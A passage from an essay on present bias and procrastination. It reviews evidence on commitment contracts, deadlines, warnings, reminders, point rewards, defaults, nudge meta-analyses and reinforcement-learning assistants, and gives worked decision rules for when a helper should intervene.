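Two thirds of the signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had generally staked less than those who passed, and several people said they had at least spent less on cigarettes. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offered commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2013), a year-long trial in which data entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay for low output and gave them nothing extra for high output. A worker who expected to work as hard as they wanted to would have no reason to choose it. Workers chose it 36 percent of the time, and it raised output by as much as an 18 percent increase in the piece rate would have. Effort also rose as workers' randomly assigned paydays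 approached. The payday effect and the contract's effect were strongly correlated, as one would expect if both came from present bias. The trial took place at a single Indian firm, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India* gives the sample as 102 employees.

Phone limits are more like the film blocker. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and the limits reduced it substantially. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, and found that people were only partly aware of these problems.

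### When the penalty is too weak

In another Philippine trial, reported in Anett John's *When Commitment Fails*, low-income people could open an account that required regular instalments. They chose the savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's 2014 summary, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, the defaulters had overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too low to make them save.

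The Friday report shows how this can happen. Writing takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit a week later. The user's β is 0.5, but suppose they think it is 0.55. They foresee that on Friday writing will seem worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, so they agree to forfeit 1 unit the following week if they don't write. They expect this to be enough, because avoiding the forfeit raises the benefit of writing to 11 units, and 0.55 × 11 = 6.05, just above the 6 units of effort. On Friday, though, they value the 11 units at only 5.5, so they watch the film and lose the forfeit as well.

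A forfeit slightly above 2 units would have got the report written, and the user wouldn't have had to pay it. With a smaller forfeit, the user would watch the film anyway and pay, so the loss grows as the forfeit approaches 2. A cautious user may still prefer a small forfeit, because they might have to pay it when something other than the film stops them writing. If the helper has a say, they should base the amount on what has got this user to work before, because the user may underestimate how large it needs to be.

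*Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) studied HIV testing in Malawi, where a substantial share of the people who chose a contract with a deposit lost the money. In three trials with forfeits, then, many of the people who volunteered for a commitment lost money without getting what they wanted. The savings account that only locked money away has less of this problem, because a client who lapses still owns the money.

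### Deadlines in theory

A friend or an employer can often set a deadline, and it requires no deposit or bank. In the report example, an earlier deadline always helps the naive user, who writes in the last week allowed. It has odder effects on users with some foresight. The table shows the value of the film each user misses. All three users have a β of one half, and the user in the last column expects a β of 0.62 in future.

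| Deadline | Naive user | Sophisticated user | User who expects 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4, as at present | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Week 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Week 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a new deadline, the user in the last column writes in week 1 because they fear slipping to week 3. A week 2 deadline removes that fear, so they go to the cinema in week 1, write in week 2 and miss a film worth 5 instead of one worth 3. Yet if someone had suggested the deadline a week earlier, the user would have seen no harm in it, because they expected to write in week 1 either way.

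The sophisticated user does best with a deadline in week 1 or week 3. With a week 3 deadline, they know that if they don't write the report in week 1, they will put it off again in week 2 and miss a film worth 8 in week 3. Even at half weight, that is worse than missing a film worth 3 now, so they write the report in week 1. With a week 2 deadline, they would wait until week 2, because they couldn't put the report off any further.

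On longer projects, the user decides how much to do each day as well as when to finish. *Interim Deadline for Procrastinators* (Razumovskii, 2023) assumes that a day's work subtracts half the square of the effort from the user's net benefit, and that each unit of effort adds 1 at the end. By the long-run standard, the best plan is 1 unit of effort a day. A user with a β of one half always plans to start doing 1 unit a day tomorrow, but does only half a unit today. Over two days, their net benefit is 0.75 instead of 1.

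Suppose they must complete 2 units by the end of the second day. They then do two thirds of a unit on the first day and four thirds on the second, for a net benefit of about 0.89. The deadline helps even though they leave most of the work until the second day. With more days before the deadline, they can put off more of the work, and they may have so much left at the end that they would have been better off without a deadline.

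In this model, naive users never set themselves a deadline and sophisticated users set the best one. Partly sophisticated users set the wrong one because they misjudge how much work they will put off. Razumovskii finds that, among partly sophisticated users with the same degree of self-knowledge, setting a deadline hurts those with a relatively mild bias but still helps those with a stronger one. This is plausible because a mildly biased user has little to gain from a deadline and can easily lose more than that by setting it badly.

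### Deadlines in experiments

The best-known study, by Ariely and Wertenbroch in 2002, is more favourable. They let 51 MBA students choose deadlines for their class assignments, and 37 chose to bind themselves. They reported that deadlines improved performance, although the students didn't always choose the best ones.

Bisin and Hyndman obtained the data from Ariely and Wertenbroch's first study and found no significant improvement on the assignments that had the deadlines. Final grades did improve significantly, but they also reflected other work. In Ariely and Wertenbroch's second study, participants with deadlines did better at proofreading but disliked the task more.

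In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) then had students at New York University put long lists of words in alphabetical order, a task that needed no particular talent. Some students had a week to do one list for 20 dollars, and others had two weeks to do three lists for 15 dollars each. Students earned nothing for a list if they missed its deadline.

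When students had one list to do, 31 percent set themselves a deadline earlier than the final date. With three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set an early deadline for the first, depending on the session. But these deadlines didn't help them finish. Students who could set their own deadlines completed 36.8 percent of the three lists, compared with 40.6 percent for students whose deadlines were set by the experimenters and 47.0 percent for students who had only the final date. The difference between students who could set their own deadlines and those who had only the final date was statistically significant. With a single list, students who could set a deadline completed more, but that difference could have been due to chance.

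Students with deadlines also did not finish earlier overall. Those with imposed deadlines completed many of their lists just before each deadline, and by then had done at least as many of the first two lists as students without deadlines. The students without deadlines then overtook them because they could still hand in lists after those dates. This suggests that a helper should be wary of a deadline after which the work no longer counts. Ariely and Wertenbroch penalized late assignments but still accepted them, which may partly explain why their results looked better.

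Mistakes caused many of the failures to finish. When a list contained an error, the software reported it without showing where it was, and students who started close to the deadline had little time to look. Those who began a few hours beforehand had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing, while those who began at least a week ahead had a chance of 70 percent or more, though early starters may simply have been more diligent. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never attempted the second. The students do not seem to have expected such problems, since those with three lists put their chance of finishing all of them at between 83 and 90 percent on average.

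Bisin and Hyndman conclude that students underestimated their own self-control and overestimated their perseverance. The first conclusion is less secure. They classified students as present-biased if their survey answers resembled those of students who set deadlines, and found that these students procrastinated over one list but not over three. This classification assumes that wanting a deadline is a sign of present bias, which is part of what the experiment should have tested. The comparison of completion rates doesn't depend on it, because the experimenters assigned students to the groups at random.

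Burger, Charness and Lynham reached a similar result in 2011. They paid students to spend 75 hours studying in a monitored room over five weeks. Requiring a certain number of hours by earlier dates, such as 15 in the first week, didn't lead more of them to finish.

### Why commitment is rarely bought

If present bias is common and people partly know about it, there should be a large market for commitment devices. Laibson addressed why there isn't one in a 2015 paper, *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* The trials above don't resolve the puzzle, because the researchers mostly gave the devices away and often took them to people's doors. Small inconveniences deterred many of the smokers. When the bank offered to collect their deposits every week, 12 percent signed up, but only 4 percent did when they had to take the money to a branch.

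Naivety explains part of this, as the report example shows. It may also discourage sellers. Ashraf and colleagues note that a bank won't find such an account profitable if it thinks most of its customers have no self-control problem or don't know they have one.

Even a sophisticated user may have a good reason to refuse the device, because something could go wrong. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the user will be ill on the first Saturday, and that they would lose 23 units by writing while ill, instead of 3. If they are bound to write in week 1 even if ill, their expected loss is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5 units. They would lose the same amount by staying free and writing in week 2, so the device is worth nothing to them. An exemption for illness would reduce the expected loss to 3.2 units, but someone would have to decide whether the user was really ill.

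Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, study this trade-off when the effort a task requires drifts up and down at random. Unbiased users never want an earlier deadline, because waiting might make the task easier. Naive users don't want one either, because they expect to behave like unbiased users. Sophisticated users sometimes do, but in the simulations they generally choose between an immediate deadline and none, because they tend to act either straight away or at the last moment. This result differs from Heidhues and Strack's proof that nobody wants an earlier deadline, because that proof assumes each day's payoff is independent of the previous day's. Whether a sophisticated user wants a deadline therefore depends on the task as well as the user.

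Other users may already have a method that works, such as Ainslie's rule of treating today's run as a test of whether they will run tomorrow. A device would help them little and might leave them worse off. For all these reasons, low demand for devices is poor evidence that self-control problems are rare, although Sugden used it that way, and it doesn't show that they are common either.

### What a request for restraint proves

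In principle, a user who pays to lose an option reveals that they expect to make a choice they now consider bad. But people also accept commitment devices for other reasons. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study of gym attendance with 1,248 participants. They offered people contracts to go more often and separately measured how inconsistent they were and how inconsistent they thought they were. They found that many people signed and then exercised more, but whether people signed had little to do with either measure. Their decisions partly reflected mistaken beliefs and haphazard judgements of what the contract was worth.

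Carrera and colleagues also gave some participants information that made them more aware of their inconsistency. This reduced demand for the contracts, although it should have increased demand if people signed because they knew their own weakness. One explanation is that participants realised they would break the contract and pay the penalty, in which case the information saved them from a mistake. Using a model of present bias, the researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that paying them for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently. The welfare estimate depends on how accurate the model is, but the underlying analysis seems sound, as Brodeur (2024) reproduced it and confirmed all the main results.

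The smokers fit this pattern. Among those who signed, 74 percent had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who refused. About half of each group said they were so addicted that they needed help. The signers were more hopeful than the refusers but no more worried about their addiction, so signing reflected confidence at least as much as self-knowledge. That makes sense for a contract that pays off only if the signer quits.

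Other evidence points the other way. Ashraf and colleagues asked clients beforehand to choose between hypothetical payments now and later. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the locked account, though the link wasn't significant for men. But some clients may have wanted the account to protect their savings from a husband or a cousin who asks for a loan.

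People may also say yes to please whoever is asking. It may be awkward to refuse a friend who has brought a contract to sign, especially after complaining for months about unfinished reports. A helper can reduce this pressure by leaving the terms with the user and waiting for them to raise the subject.

A request for a commitment device or a deadline is most informative when the user understands the terms, gives something up for the restraint and gets nothing else out of it. Such a request shows that the user expects to make a later choice that they now want to prevent. It doesn't show that the later choice would be wrong, because the sophisticated user who would rather be free on the first Saturday isn't mistaken about anything. It also doesn't show that the device will work, since John's savers asked for their devices and most of them lost money.

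When the Friday user asks for a film blocker with a forfeit, the helper should therefore show them how their last few Fridays went and ask what they think will happen if they fail again. Some users will then withdraw the request. The gym experiment suggests this is often the right decision, so the helper shouldn't talk them out of it.

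## Choosing among warnings, reminders, task redesign and defaults

A user who has sensibly turned down a film blocker still has a report to write, and a helper can do a lot without removing options or adding a penalty. The table lists these milder actions, starting with those that constrain the user least.

| Action | Cause of delay it treats | User it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None, so it suits a user who has a good reason or will act unaided | The naive user, who writes in week 4 |
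| Ask | None directly, but the answer may reveal the cause | The naive user, who honestly answers "next week" |
| Warn | A false forecast | A user who already knows they will delay |
| Remind | Forgetting | A user who remembers the report and prefers the film |
| Divide or reorder the task | Too much effort in one sitting | A naive user who expects to do it all later |
| Bring rewards forward | Present bias | A user who doesn't care about the reward |
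| Change the default | The effort of setting something up | A user for whom the default is wrong |

Asking people why they haven't acted takes little effort and can prevent a useless intervention. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A software assistant can send another reminder, but that doesn't show whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has refused the drug. Asking works less well with the naive user in the example about writing a report, who sincerely plans each time to write it next week. By the third Saturday, a warning is too late to help.

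### What a warning achieves

Suppose the helper explains the naive user's bias to them in week 1, and the user believes all of it. The user then acts as the sophisticated user does and writes in week 2, so their loss falls from 13 units to 5. It doesn't fall to 3, because the warning corrects their forecast but leaves their β at one half.

The helper could do better by saying, "If you skip this week, you'll end up writing in week 4." A user who took this literally would compare a loss of 3 now with half of 13, then stay at home and write. But the prediction stops being true once the user understands the reason for it, because they would then write in week 2. An honest helper who only gives a warning therefore can't get the loss below 5.

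The warning works equally well in week 2, when the user compares 5 with half of 13 and writes. It has no effect in week 3, since the user already knows that waiting means writing in week 4 and prefers to wait anyway. The best time for the warning is the week before the first Saturday, because a user who believes it then has a reason to accept the commitment device they would otherwise have refused, and with the device they lose only 3.

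Half believing the warning doesn't help. If the warning lowers the user's expected future β from 1 to 0.75, they still expect each week to write the following week, and they finish in week 4. Their behavior changes only if the expected β falls below 0.625.

A successful warning can do harm when the activity is a pleasure. It would lead the naive user with the film coupon to use it on the film worth 3 instead of the one worth 8.

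### Teaching people to look ahead

A helper can also train people to consider later consequences. Lieder, Callaway and colleagues tried this with a computer game in *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*. Players chose a route with three stops, each with a hidden gain or loss that they could uncover for a dollar. Players could gain or lose at most 4 dollars at the first stop but as much as 48 at the last, so a good player looked at the possible last stops first. The researchers classed players who looked only at the first stops as present-biased, and 38 percent of the untutored players did this in the first round. After a poor click, the tutoring program highlighted the stop the player should have uncovered and made the player wait, with longer waits for worse clicks.

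After 30 rounds, 9.4 percent of the untutored players still looked only at the first stops, while none of the tutored players did. Nearly 51 percent of the tutored players had learned to start from the last stops, compared with about 26 percent of the untutored players. In another experiment, players tried a harder version of the game a day after their training. Those who had practised with the tutor made 38.0 dollars a round, compared with 24.2 for those who had only read the principle. Those who had read it and watched a video of good play did as well as the tutored group, making 38.8.

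These results are clear, with about 50 people in each group, but they come from a game in which nothing is tedious or tempting. A player who never uncovers the last stop hasn't chosen a pleasure now over a larger one later, so the tutor seems to correct something closer to poor foresight than to a low β. Lieder and colleagues leave for future work whether the training changes everyday decisions. The video's success suggests that a helper who wants a user to think ahead should work through an example with them, because stating the rule did much less.

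### Reminding the user and dividing the work

A reminder helps someone who would act if they remembered the task. A naive user with a β of 0.75 writes the report in week 1 if they remember it. If they forget, they write it in week 2 and lose 5 units instead of 3, so a reminder on the first Saturday saves them 2 units. A reminder doesn't help the user with a β of one half, because they remember the report every week and each time decide to write it the following week.

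Dividing the task can help a user who remembers it. Writing the Friday report takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit later, so with β at one half it feels worth 5 − 6 = −1. Suppose two Fridays remain before it is due, and the helper shows the user how to write half on each. On the first Friday, the plan feels worth 5 − 3 − 1.5 = 0.5. On the second, finishing feels worth 5 − 3 = 2. A sophisticated user knows they won't write the whole report on the second Friday, so they start on the first.

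A naive user thinks they will write the whole report next Friday, which feels worth half of (10 − 6), or 2. They prefer that to starting now, but when next Friday comes they watch a film. A warning alone wouldn't help them either, because the undivided report would still feel worth −1. They write the report only if it is divided and they are also warned.

The sizes of the parts matter too. The first sitting has to take between 1 and 4 units of effort. If it takes more than 4, the user won't start. If it takes less than 1, the user will stop on the second Friday because more than 5 units will be left. So the popular advice to begin with a tiny step can fail, unless starting makes the rest easier. Sometimes the helper only needs to change the order of the parts. If one part of the report takes 4.5 units and the other takes 1.5, a sophisticated user will finish it if the lighter part comes first,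 but won't start if the heavier one does.

Software can also make it easier to pick up unfinished work. *Walk in Their Shoes to Navigate Your Own Path* (2025) describes CatAlyst, an extension that uses a language model to generate content for a piece of writing so the user has something to resume from.

### Bringing rewards forward

In the four-Saturday example, the user gets the reward for the report later, whichever week they write it. If the client paid on the day instead, the user would count this week's payment in full and next week's at half. They would write in week 1 as long as the payment was worth more than 1 unit to them. A treat that the helper provides on the day works the same way. But a helper who raises the offer after each refusal gives the user a reason to wait. If the helper offered 1.1 units in week 1 and the user expected 3 in week 2, the user would compare a net loss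 of 1.9 now with half of a net loss of 2 later, and go to the cinema.

When nobody has a payment to bring forward, points may do instead. Lieder's team calculates them with a rule from machine learning. With δ at 1, it is:

points for a step = best total still achievable after it − best total achievable before it

On Friday, the best the user can still achieve is 10 − 6 = 4. Once they have written the report, 10 units are still to come, so writing earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. If they watch the film and abandon the report, nothing is to come, so they lose 4 points. Subtracting the effort of 6 from the points for writing gives 0, while the film stays at −4 because it takes no effort. Someone who thought only about Friday afternoon would therefore write, and the difference of 4 equals the long-run value of writing. The rule also gives no net reward for busywork, because a user who ends up back where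 they started has lost as many points as they gained.

The calculation counts a point as equal to a unit of enjoyment, though a point probably doesn't feel as good. But the Friday user is only 1 unit short of choosing to write, so the points might work even if they feel much less valuable than units of enjoyment.

Scientific American reports an experiment in which the team offered 120 people 20 dollars each to finish five writing assignments before a distant deadline. Of those who saw points calculated by the rule, 85 percent finished, compared with 56 percent of the rest. Some of the rest saw the same number of points for every assignment, and they did no better than people who saw no points. The calculated points mainly got people started. About 95 percent of everyone who finished the first assignment went on to finish all five.

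This is strong evidence that well-chosen points can help with a paid task, but weaker evidence about personal goals, because the points showed people how much closer each assignment brought them to real money. Among participants who saw the points as virtual dollars, 92 percent finished, compared with 79 percent of those who saw plain points, though that difference could be due to chance.

Badly chosen points can make things worse. In a later experiment by the same team, people had ten assignments, five for a project that paid 20 dollars and five for one that paid 1 dollar. When points depended only on an assignment's length, 42 percent of people worked on the 1-dollar project, compared with 33 percent without points and 11 percent with calculated points. The calculated points didn't significantly increase the share of people who finished the 20-dollar project.

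The exact calculation quickly becomes too large for a computer as the number of projects on a real to-do list grows, so *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) offers an approximation. The points also depend on what the user says each goal is worth. In an example from *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (2021), the program at one stage gives 10.11 points for slacking off and at most 7.0 for any task towards the next goal. This is good advice only if the goal matters as little as the user said, which it may not if they entered the numbers while wanting to watch a film.

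Rewards can also make work more pleasant without getting more of it done. Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti (2026), in *Gamification Box*, had 118 people memorise meaningless syllables for three minutes, with two one-minute breaks. During the breaks, one group watched videos they chose and the other watched a public service advertisement. The first group rated the task as more fun (3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.45) but didn't remember significantly more. Nobody could put the task off, so the experiment can't show whether such breaks reduce procrastination.

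### Changing the default

A default is what happens if the user does nothing, so it works best when doing nothing can achieve the goal. O'Donoghue and Rabin's employee never joins a pension scheme because he keeps meaning to research the best plan. If his employer enrols him in the simple one, he starts saving at once. With a report, the user still has to do the writing. The helper can have the laptop open on the draft with the film site closed, but the Friday user can still reach the film in a click or two.

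The benefit of automatic saving is how much more the employee saves than he would have anyway. Someone who would have joined the plan on his own after two years gains two years of saving, and less if he spends the money when he changes jobs. A helper who compares savers with non-savers in the first month will therefore overestimate the gain.

Naive users can also get stuck in a default that doesn't suit them, even when they are formally free to opt out. Suppose the user loses 1 unit a day by staying in it and β is 0.9. Waiting a day makes the effort of opting out feel a tenth smaller but adds a day's loss, which feels like 0.9 units. The user therefore opts out today if that takes less than 9 units of effort, but if it takes more, they put it off every day and keep losing. The helper therefore needs to make opting out easy.

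### How much nudges achieve on average

Reminders and defaults are both nudges, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging*, by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, combined the published studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, about two thirds of people who received a nudge would score above the average of those who didn't.

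Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which inflates such averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method meant to correct for this.

| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
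| Assistance with decisions, including reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence for nudges remains, which slightly overstates their own results. For assistance nudges, the data were about nine times as likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not. For structure nudges, the data were inconclusive. When the researchers used only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average effect was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. Effects also varied within every type of nudge, so some nudges may work well.

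The most useful figures for a helper come from trials collected whether or not they were published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, involving 23 million people. In these trials, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or about one extra person for every 70 nudged, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute around 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

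*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with broader evidence. It combined 269 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a spread of 0.129 around the corrected average. If the effects follow a bell curve, nearly a third are below zero.

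Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object that averages like these combine results that can't sensibly be compared. They have a point, since an average over menus, letters and pension forms can't predict how one user will respond to one reminder. But it is still a reason not to expect much from an untested nudge. The user's own wishes are a better guide. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of self-regulation research, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and disclosing the nudge doesn't change its effect. A reminder or default is therefore more likely to help a user who still wants to finish the report than one who has stopped caring.

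### Conversational assistants

A chatbot can ask, warn, remind and divide a task in one conversation, but the closest trials from 2026 only tested help with setting goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026), 543 people set personal goals with one of five chatbots. Step-by-step guidance combined with feedback led to better goals and better if-then plans, such as "when I finish breakfast, I'll open the draft". It didn't make people more committed to their goals or more inclined to carry out the plans. Present-biased users usually have good intentions already, so they may need something other than a better plan.

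In a second, two-week trial, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to a career coach based on the language model Claude Sonnet, a written questionnaire on the same topics, or no support. The 323 people in the analysis later rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The coach did significantly better than no support but not significantly better than the questionnaire, though people who used it felt more accountable for their goals.

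Feeling accountable may have influenced people's ratings as well as their work, because someone who feels answerable to a coach may be reluctant to report doing nothing. Many people also dropped out of the questionnaire group at the start, when the software made them spend at least twenty minutes on the questions. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which could hide an advantage of the coach. For now, a helper without a chatbot can reasonably start with a few written questions. Across all three groups, felt accountability fell from 3.51 to 3.13 by the end of the two weeks, so a single conversation may not keep a user feeling accountable through a longer project.

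### Signs that the help is failing

A user who finds the help annoying may say so, or may agree to everything just to end the conversation. The helper can ask on a quiet day whether the user wants to keep the reminders, and take any hesitation seriously.

Users can also start ignoring reminders without being annoyed by them. Someone who read the first reminder and thought about it may dismiss the tenth unread. Sending more reminders makes this worse. A reminder is easier to take seriously if it comes only when the user has a free afternoon and an unfinished report. A helper who predicts a delay every week and is often wrong also loses credibility, so the user won't believe a warning that could save them 8 units.

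The user may also swap one indulgence for another. If they turn off the film but spend the afternoon on their phone, a helper who counts hours of film will wrongly record a success. Counting finished pages avoids this mistake, though the helper should also check whether the user gave up sleep or another task to write them.

To find out whether the gains last, the helper can stop for a couple of weeks and see what the user does. If the user starts missing deadlines again, any training has failed, because it was supposed to leave them able to manage alone. But a calendar reminder, like a pair of glasses, only has to work while it is in use, so the relapse is no reason to stop reminders that take no effort to continue.

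## Working out whether to act when the user's bias is uncertain

A helper is seldom certain that a user is procrastinating. Someone who leaves the report alone on the first Saturday may be drifting towards week 4, or may have a fever and a sensible plan to write next week. An action that rescues the first user can hurt the second. If p is the probability that the user is making a mistake, the helper can weigh the two possibilities with this rule:

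act if p × (gain to a mistaken user) > (1 − p) × (loss to a user with a good reason) + cost of interfering

This rule takes the test that Camerer and colleagues proposed for regulations and applies it to one person. The helper estimates p, the probability that the user is biased, from their diagnosis, and measures the gains and losses by their chosen welfare standard. They use the rule to rank only actions they are entitled to take. Ding and colleagues likewise propose that software assistants first discard any action that lacks consent or oversteps the user's stated limits, then choose among the rest, including doing nothing.

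### Two users who look alike

Suppose that with probability p the user is the naive one from the report example, who would write in week 4 and lose 13 units. Otherwise the user has no bias but is ill in week 1, and would lose 10, 5, 8 or 13 units by writing in week 1, 2, 3 or 4. Left alone, the ill user recovers and writes in week 2, losing 5.

By the long-run standard, forcing the user to write in week 1 leaves the naive user 10 units better off and the ill user 5 units worse off. Forcing is therefore worthwhile if 10p is more than 5(1 − p), which means p must be above 1/3.

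The helper could instead impose a penalty of 1 unit, felt the same day, for not writing in week 1. The naive user then compares a loss of 3 from writing now with a loss of 3.5 from waiting (2.5 plus the penalty), so they write, gain the full 10 units and avoid the penalty. The ill user still waits, and the penalty leaves them only 1 unit worse off.

If the helper gives a warning and the user believes it, the naive user writes in week 2, which saves them 8 units. The ill user was going to write then anyway and loses nothing. The helper can also say nothing in week 1 and wait until the second Saturday. By then the ill user has recovered and sits down to write without help, while the naive user sets off for the cinema. If the helper insists then, the naive user also saves 8 units.

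| Action | Gain to the naive user | Loss to the ill user | Expected gain | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force writing in week 1 | 10 | 5 | 15p − 5 | 1/3 |
| Penalty of 1 for missing week 1 | 10 | 1 | 11p − 1 | 1/11 |
| Warning that the user believes | 8 | 0 | 8p | 0 |
| Wait, then insist in week 2 | 8 | 0 | 8p | 0 |

The penalty is better than force unless the user is certain to be naive, because it helps a naive user just as much and lets an ill user opt out by accepting the penalty. The warning is better than the penalty when p is below 1/3. If the helper isn't allowed to impose penalties, the warning is better than force when p is below 5/7.

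These rankings depend on the details. A user with a β of 0.35 would count the delay as a loss of 1.75 + 1 = 2.75, which is less than 3, so they would go to the cinema, pay the penalty and still write in week 4. Force works whatever β is. If the user has only an even chance of believing a warning, the warning gains 4p on average, and the penalty does better when p is above 1/7. Waiting before intervening doesn't depend on the user's belief, but it distinguishes the two users only because the ill one is well again by week 2.

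The answer also depends on the welfare standard. Under the user's week 1 preferences, the later loss counts for only half, so the naive user gains 3.5 units from writing in week 1 instead of week 4. Force would then be worthwhile only if p were above about 0.59.

A helper who has only a vague idea of p can still use the table. If p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, force might lose 2 units on average or gain 2.5, but the other three actions gain on average across the whole range.

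### Adding the cost of interfering

Even a kind interruption takes time and may annoy the user. If these drawbacks amount to c units per intervention, intervening is worthwhile when p is above (loss + c) ÷ (gain + loss). The table shows how c changes the thresholds.

| Action | No cost | Cost of 1 | Cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Penalty | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Believed warning | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

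A helper who warns everyone now needs some reason to suspect a bias. Waiting and then insisting keeps its advantage because only the naive user ever experiences the intervention, so it is worthwhile at any value of p as long as its downside is less than 8 units. A helper who dislikes insisting can save the warning for the second Saturday, when it works just as well and only the naive user needs to hear it. The helper does have to find out what the user is doing that day, which some users would mind more than the warning.

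Lost credibility also counts against warning the user. If each needless warning makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to believe a true one, the loss is 0.8 units, which alone raises the threshold for a warning from 0 to 1/11.

An institution with one rule for everybody can't wait and see like this. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) describes the objection that even an all-knowing official couldn't in practice set a separate rule for each person, so that a law requiring airbags, for example, must cover every car or none, and harms many people while helping others. Suppose a university has 1,000 students with a report to write, of whom 200 are naive and 800 are ill. Forcing them all to write in week 1 loses 2,000 units. The penalty gains 1,200 units but leaves 800 students slightly worse off. A warning, if believed, gains 1,600 units and harms nobody.

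### Software that makes users more patient

So far, the helper has had to decide only once or twice whether to intervene. A software assistant that supports someone through months of physiotherapy has to decide every day, and may need to learn what works from a few dozen attempts. Researchers have approached this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well.

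Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, treat the person as a planner who weighs a distant goal, such as a working shoulder, against the unpleasantness of each physical therapy session. The assistant can do nothing, make the session less of a burden, for instance by offering a badge or cash, or make the person more patient, for instance by guiding them through imagining a future event as if it were happening now. The effect is gone by the next session. The assistant's score rises when the person reaches the goal, and falls when they drop out and whenever the assistant intervenes.

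The best policy in this model divides the person's progress into three stretches. In the first, nothing the assistant does would get the person to act. In the second, an intervention works. In the third, the person carries on without help.

For example, suppose that recovery is worth 10 units, each session costs 2, quitting is worth nothing and the user's δ is 0.5 per session. With one session left, doing it is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the user does it unaided. With two left, carrying on is worth 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, so they quit. Now suppose the assistant can raise δ to 0.8 for the day. Carrying on is then worth 2.8 with two sessions left and 0.24 with three, but −1.8 with four. The assistant should therefore step in only when two or three sessions remain.

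If interventions are burdensome, the assistant should start later, when the person is closer to their goal. But in this model, a person who skips sessions makes no progress, so an assistant that waits for them to get closer will in practice never intervene. If interventions backfire, the best policy is never to intervene.

Two of the simulated people show how much the best policy varies. Both were extremely impatient, with a δ of 0.1, and had five stages to complete. The best policy was to intervene only at the last stage for the person who found the work very unpleasant, and at every stage except the last for the person who found it mildly unpleasant.

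Nofshin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people and mainly reported results for those who could reach the goal under the best possible policy. This makes methods easier to compare but leaves out the people an assistant would bother without helping them reach the goal. The researchers also assumed that interventions stay equally effective when repeated, though they acknowledge that the effect often fades in digital programmes.

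A deeper problem for a helper concerned with present bias is that the people in this model discount exponentially, so they are impatient but never break a plan. The assistant can't claim to be restoring an intention the person abandoned, so its only justification for interfering is the person's long-term goal. Nofshin and colleagues partly accept this, saying that an assistant should help only people who already have a long-term goal and must not change that goal.

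A helper can also alter the task without tampering with how the user values the future. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), which builds on Kleinberg and Oren's task graphs, the helper removes distracting steps or adds shortcuts so that a present-biased user completes the important parts and reaches the end. Removing a step still takes away an option, though.

### Preferring a needless intervention to a missed one

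Planning for a hyperbolic user takes far more computation than planning for an exponential one. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant could treat a hyperbolic user as exponential and still intervene at the right times. The usual approximation sets the discount factor δ to e^(−k), where k is the steepness of the user's hyperbolic curve, but they propose 1/(1 + k).

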